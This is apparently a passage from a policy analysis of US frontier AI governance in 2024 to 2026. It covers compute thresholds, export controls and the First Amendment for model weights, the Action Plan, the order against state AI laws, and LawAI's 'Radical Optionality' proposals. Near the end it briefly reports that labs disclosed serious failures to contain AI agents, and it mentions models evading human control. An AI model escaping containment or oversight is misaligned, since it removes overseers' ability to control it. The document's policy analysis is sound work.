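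According to the think tank Third Way, most laws that define frontier models do so by training compute, the number of operations used in training. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) calls compute thresholds imperfect but "currently one of the best options available" for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

The main advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer can do the arithmetic before training begins, as in the example above. Biden's order also defined dual-use foundation models by their capabilities, but nobody can measure those before a model exists, and a developer might dispute the result afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without an explicit exemption.

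But compute is only a stand-in for danger, and better training methods weaken the link between the two. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives an example based on parameter count instead. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the older model was big enough to meet the definition in Biden's order. Specialised models can be even smaller, and some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

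*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises the more basic objection that nearly every major AI regulation assumes models improve mainly because developers use more data and compute in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers had since found other ways to improve models, such as letting them work longer on each question. BIS's definition of training included later stages such as reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses while answering questions. The proposal also did not make clear whether a company had to add together the compute from separate training stages. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and the same again in reinforcement learning might have argued that neither run exceeded the reporting threshold.

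*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to decide which models developers must report to the government and which need testing. The tests would then help decide what safeguards a model needs. This approach suits a reporting rule because including a harmless model creates some paperwork for its developer. Under a licensing rule, the same mistake could delay a useful product, so a threshold that is good enough for reporting may be too crude for licensing.

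Compute thresholds also need updating, but it is not obvious whether they should be raised or lowered. NTIA pointed out that as training gets cheaper, a given amount of compute produces a more capable model, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But far more people can then afford to train such models, and a government may be unable to enforce a rule against all of them, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Winter and Bullock's LawAI article on the "governance misspecification problem" discusses compute thresholds as one example of a rule whose wording can stop matching its purpose.

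An agency with technical staff is the obvious candidate to do the updating, but American courts may resist. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Institute for Law & AI warned in a blog post that defining "frontier AI" could be such a matter in some settings. A reporting duty for 15 companies seems unlikely to raise a major question, though a licensing system for the whole industry might.

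In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), LawAI suggested how a legislature could delegate updates to an agency while limiting its discretion. The law would name a competent body, fund the data and expert advice it needed, set regular review dates and limit how far each update could go. The European Union similarly lets the European Commission amend the thresholds in its AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, has noted that California's later law, SB 53, requires only a yearly reassessment.

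LawAI's approach looks sensible for a reporting rule. Companies would know when a change might come and roughly how large it could be, and the agency could update an outdated number without waiting for legislators. But the approach would not help with a small but dangerous biological model, which needs a separate test.

### Whether the government can restrict published weights

Under a reporting rule, officials learn about a model, but its developer can still put the weights online. Export law is an unpromising way to prevent that, because the EAR generally exempt software and data that a person has "published", meaning made available to the public with no restriction on passing them on. BIS may therefore be able to require a license before a company sends secret weights to a customer abroad, but not before it publishes them.

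BIS followed this distinction in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its rule on the spread of AI technology required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not for open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply.

BIS wrote the exemption for published software and could try to narrow it, but doing so would raise First Amendment questions. In the 1990s the government required a license to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place. The court later withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear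 the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should also consider what the code does.

In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI wrote that courts had struck down the encryption rules, which makes the precedent sound firmer than it is. LawAI also argued that the government might have a better case for restricting weights than for restricting other software, because weights are "purely functional rather than communicative." Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but weights are billions of numbers that run a computer and that people cannot read.

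Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, took the opposite view on behalf of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. "Like object code, model weights communicate information to a computer," they wrote, so people who want to publish them have a protected interest in doing so. This reasoning is too broad, since it would make any instruction to any machine speech. A better objection is that scientists share weights with each other to study them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, listed research on how models work internally among the benefits of openness and advised the government to tailor any restriction to the First Amendment.

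LawAI was right to say only that the argument for restricting weights "may be stronger". If judges followed *Junger*, the function of the weights would help the government but not settle the case, and the reason for the restriction would matter too. NTIA thought a rule would face fewer legal challenges if it were based on what a model could do, such as evade human control, than if it were based on expression.

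LawAI mentioned the EAR rule against "supporting" weapons work as one possible way around the problem. It is doubtful that a court would apply the rule to publicly posted weights, because it requires the person to know that their help may assist a prohibited project.

### NTIA's study of open-weight models

NTIA asked for comments on open weights in February 2024 and received 332. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and to get better at predicting when highly capable AI might arrive. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) opposed any restriction on open models. It compared the issue to the fight over encryption and argued that controls would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive without reducing the risks.

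NTIA's report, published on 30 July 2024, recommended no restrictions for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It assessed marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other technology. For example, if a web search would give a criminal the same help, restricting the model would achieve little.

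NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance and act when a model crossed one. In an example from an appendix, if someone with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials.

Waiting is risky when developers cannot withdraw a released model, and NTIA admitted that proof of a danger might appear only after a developer had built or released the model. It therefore proposed watching closed models, which usually gain new abilities first. It called the delay before open models catch up the "policymaking runway" and recommended that the government require audits of some leading closed models where it had the authority.

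This plan works only if the government can respond before the delay ends. Rulemaking is slow, so a delay of several months would not be enough unless officials had prepared the rule beforehand. NTIA also said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It cited the reporting duty in Biden's order as one of the steps already taken to gather evidence, but that duty ended less than six months later.

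## The Action Plan, state AI laws and the case for new federal powers, 2025 to 2026

Three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a new national plan on AI. OSTP requested public comments on 6 February 2025 and received 10,068 relevant responses by the 15 March deadline, according to NITRD's web page *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. Just Security reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks responded. LawAI gave its view in a commentary on the day the plan came out. The commentary does not mention an earlier submission to OSTP, so it is not evidence that LawAI influenced the plan.

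### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies and does not by itself place duties on AI developers.

Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed most of the plan's national security proposals. He was pleased that the government would test frontier models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Much of this work would fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body previously called the AI Safety Institute. He also praised the proposals to protect model weights from theft, prepare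 for AI emergencies and close gaps in chip export controls. The plan did not bring back mandatory reporting by developers, so officials would depend on companies' cooperation to learn about new models.

Some recommendations had little to do with catastrophes. Paul Hastings, a law firm, lists one that would limit federal contracts to developers whose language models are "objective and free from ideological bias". Like Hegseth's later contract terms, this would use federal purchasing for a purpose other than making models safer.

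The Action Plan is much more favourable to open-weight models than NTIA's cautious report was a year earlier. It treats open models as a national asset, because start-ups can build on them without depending on one supplier and because American models could become the standard abroad. It leaves developers to decide whether to publish their weights, and it recommends helping researchers and start-ups get computing power. It contains no test for deciding when a release would be too dangerous. If CAISI found that a closed model could help someone build a weapon, the government would still have no agreed response for when an equally capable open model appeared. Bullock's ten highlights do not include open models.

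The plan recommended that agencies consider a state's "regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Bullock thought this was sensible compared with an outright ban on state regulation, but he had trouble finding any significant AI-related federal funding that went to states. He also doubted a suggestion that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could use its power over telecommunications to override state AI laws.

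### The order against state AI laws

In June 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A draft executive order with a similar aim leaked on 19 November, and the next day LawAI published a response, Bullock's *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025). Trump signed a very similar order on 11 December, and Bullock updated his analysis in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025).

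His starting point was that a President generally cannot displace state law by signing an order. Congress can do so by passing a statute, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, and an agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. Trump's order did not claim to cancel any state law. He instead directed officials to do five things:

- The Attorney General would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
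- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.
- The FCC would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The FTC would argue that its own statute overrides some state laws against algorithmic discrimination.
- Two White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress.

The administration wants a single national rule. It argues that developers sell the same model in every state, so fifty sets of requirements would raise costs and slow American companies down. Small companies would be affected most, since they have fewer lawyers to keep track of the requirements. LawAI accepts much of this argument and would also prefer uniform federal requirements for frontier models. It disagrees about timing, because Trump wanted to remove state laws before Congress had replaced them.

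The final order was a little milder than the draft. White House staff removed a dismissive remark about catastrophic risks and a reference to California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish their plans for managing such risks. Bullock lowered his estimate of the likelihood that the government would act against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". The final order protects state child safety laws, but only from the bill that the advisers were to draft. The task force could still sue over such laws, and agencies could withhold grants because of them.

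The White House published its recommendations for that bill in March 2026. It wanted Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, without creating a new federal regulator for AI. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress enacts them, which Bullock had considered unlikely.

### Lawsuits under the Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not obstruct that commerce too much, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws violate it.

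The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case about a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions. The Supreme Court upheld the law even though almost all of that pork came from other states. Bullock reads the decision to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favours local businesses over out-of-state ones, which the main state AI laws don't do.

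Challengers prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.*, a 1970 case in which Arizona wanted its cantaloupes packed inside the state. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock replied that Arizona was only protecting its growers' interests, whereas the AI laws are meant to protect public safety. To strike down New York's RAISE Act, a judge would have to disagree with the state's legislature and decide that the law's safety benefits were too small.

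The argument is weak but not absurd, because *Ross* did not abolish the *Pike* test, which six of the nine justices wanted to keep. Bullock called the argument "legally meritless" in November and "legally dubious" in December, and the second description is more accurate. A challenger would still have to prove that SB 53 heavily burdens interstate commerce, and the law mostly requires documents that the leading developers already publish.

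The task force, which the Attorney General set up in January 2026, could also claim that existing federal regulations override a state law. Bullock expected it to find few good cases, since there were hardly any federal AI regulations and companies could have brought such lawsuits themselves. Elon Musk's company xAI soon did sue California, but on a different ground, challenging the state's training data transparency law partly to protect its trade secrets. LawAI published two commentaries on the case in January 2026.

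### Broadband money and other grants

Bullock thought the funding threat could affect state laws more than any other part of the order. Congress created a $42.45 billion programme in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it, and NTIA divided the money among 56 states and territories. In June 2025 NTIA withdrew its approval for states' plans to spend an estimated $21 billion or more of it on things other than building networks. Trump told Commerce to withhold this money, as far as the law allowed, from states with "onerous" AI laws.

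The obvious objection is that Congress set a formula for the money and did not authorise NTIA to withhold it over an unrelated policy. The order's rationale is that a patchwork of AI laws might hold back the applications that use fast networks. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, because a disclosure rule for AI companies doesn't stop anyone from building those networks.

States had recently won a similar case. The Transportation Department had tried to make grant recipients help enforce immigration law, and in November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against it. The court held that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily in violation of the Administrative Procedure Act, and violated the constitutional limits on attaching conditions to federal money.

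In his first commentary, Bullock thought states could plausibly make all three arguments about broadband. By December he had found two provisions in the broadband statute that weakened the states' position. One exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. The other requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might get around the second by arguing that NTIA had acted outside the statute altogether, but courts rarely accept that argument. He therefore said that nobody knew who would win.

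A state may give in long before a court decides. Poor rural states need the money most. California and New York, whose laws matter most to frontier developers, can manage without it, so the threat is weakest against them. Trump also told every agency to look for other discretionary grants it could withhold. These grants are worth more than $250 billion a year, but whether an agency can legally withhold one will depend on how much freedom Congress gave it over that grant.

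### The FCC and the FTC

An agency can override state law only within the area Congress has assigned to it. The FCC regulates telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, concluded that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies find new powers in old statutes, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Bullock knew of no FCC power comparable to the one BIS had used under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. BIS would therefore have been a more natural choice for a national reporting rule, although section 705 would not clearly displace state laws.

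The FTC's task was to argue that some state laws force companies to deceive people. The main target was Colorado's AI Act, which requires "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to the order, an AI system might have to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. Bullock considers the Colorado law bad, but he thought the FTC would lose. The law covers only discrimination that is already unlawful, and nothing in it appears to require a false answer. Even a false answer need not be deceptive if the company tells its customers enough about how the system works. As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used this part of its statute to override a state civil rights or consumer law, and a policy statement generally cannot do so on its own.

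LawAI's overall judgment that the order was stronger as a threat than as law is well supported. The judgment is least certain for the broadband money, where the government has real leverage and a favourable standard of review.

### Radical optionality

LawAI's alternative is in an essay of April 2026. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. LawAI has made this the main theme of its work for 2026. The argument depends on four assumptions:

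- AI could bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring or how best to manage them.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

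The essay does not try to prove the first assumption. If all four hold, a government that starts late will either do nothing or panic and adopt rules that may harm companies without protecting anyone.

Winter and Bullock emphasize the distinction between limiting what developers may do and improving what officials know and can do. A ban on training runs above a certain size closes off an option, whereas requiring developers to report their safety tests keeps that option open and gives the government a better basis for choosing.

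"Radical" refers to how much governments should spend. Winter and Bullock would accept almost any financial cost, even for a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. A programme costing C, with a probability p of producing a benefit B, is worth its cost if pB > C. At p = 0.05, the benefit must be more than 20 times the cost, so a $1 billion programme would need to produce over $20 billion if it worked. That is small compared with the benefits of an industrial revolution, but Winter and Bullock assume only "some positive impact", which might be worth far less than $20 billion. Two programmes may also compete for the same few experts, even when money is plentiful.

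Most of their proposals concern information. They want companies to report sensitive material to the federal government and disclose the rest publicly, followed by independent audits. They would also protect employees who warn the government about serious dangers, even when no one has broken a law. SB 53's protections cover only staff whose jobs involve catastrophic risk. Winter and Bullock describe the burden of the old BIS proposal as roughly five companies sending an email every few months. BIS's own estimate was much higher, though still small for companies of this size.

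They would write CAISI into statute, give it more money and a wider mandate, and subsidise independent testing organisations. Agencies would also set up secure ways to share information with each other and with allied governments before an emergency. The government would publish voluntary security standards for AI labs and could make them a condition of grants and contracts.

Winter and Bullock want agencies to have the legal authority to change rules. They point to SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have needed a new statute to lower the threshold. Winter and Bullock also suggest conditional rules, which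 take effect only if a stated event occurs. They want Congress to decide on a federal approach to each problem before it preempts state rules on that problem.

### Finding people for government

Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important part of the plan. AI companies can pay many times a government salary, and federal hiring is slow. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times CAISI's funding, and Winter and Bullock think even that is too little. Their ideas include a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They also suggest changing the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from outside, so that agencies could borrow from AI companies too.

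In 2025 LawAI's US team published a report on bringing technical talent into government during an AI-related national security crisis. In February 2026 Alex Jumper wrote a LawAI commentary on the difficulties facing the US Tech Force, a new federal programme to recruit technologists. The idea of a reserve also has support on the right, where the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a "Tech Force Reserve" whose members would keep their private careers. A reserve would be quicker to build than a permanent staff, but the government would need strict rules on conflicts of interest because many of the best members would work for the companies under scrutiny.

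### Objections to waiting and to preparing

People who want stricter rules now can turn LawAI's fourth assumption against it by arguing that if institutions take years to build, so do laws. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Even with excellent information, a government could not stop a dangerous release without the legal power to do so. Some people therefore want a licensing system like the one for new medicines, in which a developer must prove that a system is safe before releasing it.

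Winter and Bullock reply that authoritarian countries would carry on anyway, that AI might prevent a catastrophe, and that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. The last argument is weak, because a technology that ended civilisation would leave nobody to record it. They are more convincing about how badly governments predict technology. For example, Congress regulated home audio recording in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete. Conditional rules would partly answer the objection about delay, since Congress could pass them before they were needed. Winter and Bullock present these rules as one option among several, though their argument seems to depend on them.

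Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) makes a narrower criticism. It argues against rules aimed at individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on computing power and the software around the model. A model that passes its tests could become more dangerous once a company connects it to new tools. Winter and Bullock are open to this argument, and they criticise the EU's AI Act for focusing on models in a way that regulators can't change.

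Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", relying on existing laws and voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock answer that almost nobody would apply this to nuclear weapons, and that a truly transformative AI could matter as much to national security. Their answer works only for people who already accept that such AI may be coming, since someone who expects AI to develop like ordinary software has no reason to support preparing for transformative AI.

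The more serious worry is that officials will use whatever powers they have. Because of this worry, Winter and Bullock leave out any expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. LawAI's 2024 survey had given the Act more emphasis, ranking it first among existing powers. Critics gained another example two months after the essay, when Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. But Commerce used a power it already had, and a better-staffed CAISI might have settled the dispute over how serious the flaw was.

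### Incident reporting and the bills in Congress

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute each disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). On 24 August, LawAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held an event on how policymakers should respond. According to LawAI, Mackenzie Arnold said at the event that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". He called for compulsory incident reports, a power to investigate serious cases, and more information about how companies use models internally. He also wanted the government to plan its response before the next major incident.

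The public knew about these failures because the organisations had disclosed them, so voluntary reporting had partly worked. But outsiders cannot tell how many other failures went unreported, or check a company's account of what happened. Investigators could do that, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash.

An incident report follows an event, unlike the quarterly reports in the abandoned BIS rule, and it can reveal a problem that a company's tests missed. Existing law might support part of Arnold's proposal, since section 705 also allows inspections of premises and sworn testimony. Bullock's argument for the BIS rule seems to cover incident reports too. But a President can drop such a duty as easily as Trump dropped Biden's, which is a good reason to want a statute.

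The main bills before Congress in 2026 would each supply part of what LawAI wants:

| Proposal | What it would do | How it compares with LawAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protect employees who report serious dangers to the government | Winter and Bullock support it, but it depends on someone coming forward |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they join a federal testing programme | Closer to licensing than anything in *Radical Optionality* |
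| House bill on AI standards and testing | Put CAISI into statute | Matches the essay's first step for federal testing |
| White House recommendations | Override burdensome state AI laws without a new regulator | LawAI would settle the federal rules first |

Senator Chuck Grassley's whistleblower bill has support from both parties. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, but Winter and Bullock wrote in April that people in Washington treated it as a messaging bill with no serious chance of passing. Of the four proposals, the Act comes closest to giving the government the kind of compulsory access that Arnold wants, though it focuses on testing systems before deployment. The containment failures suggest that the government also needs access while companies are using systems internally.
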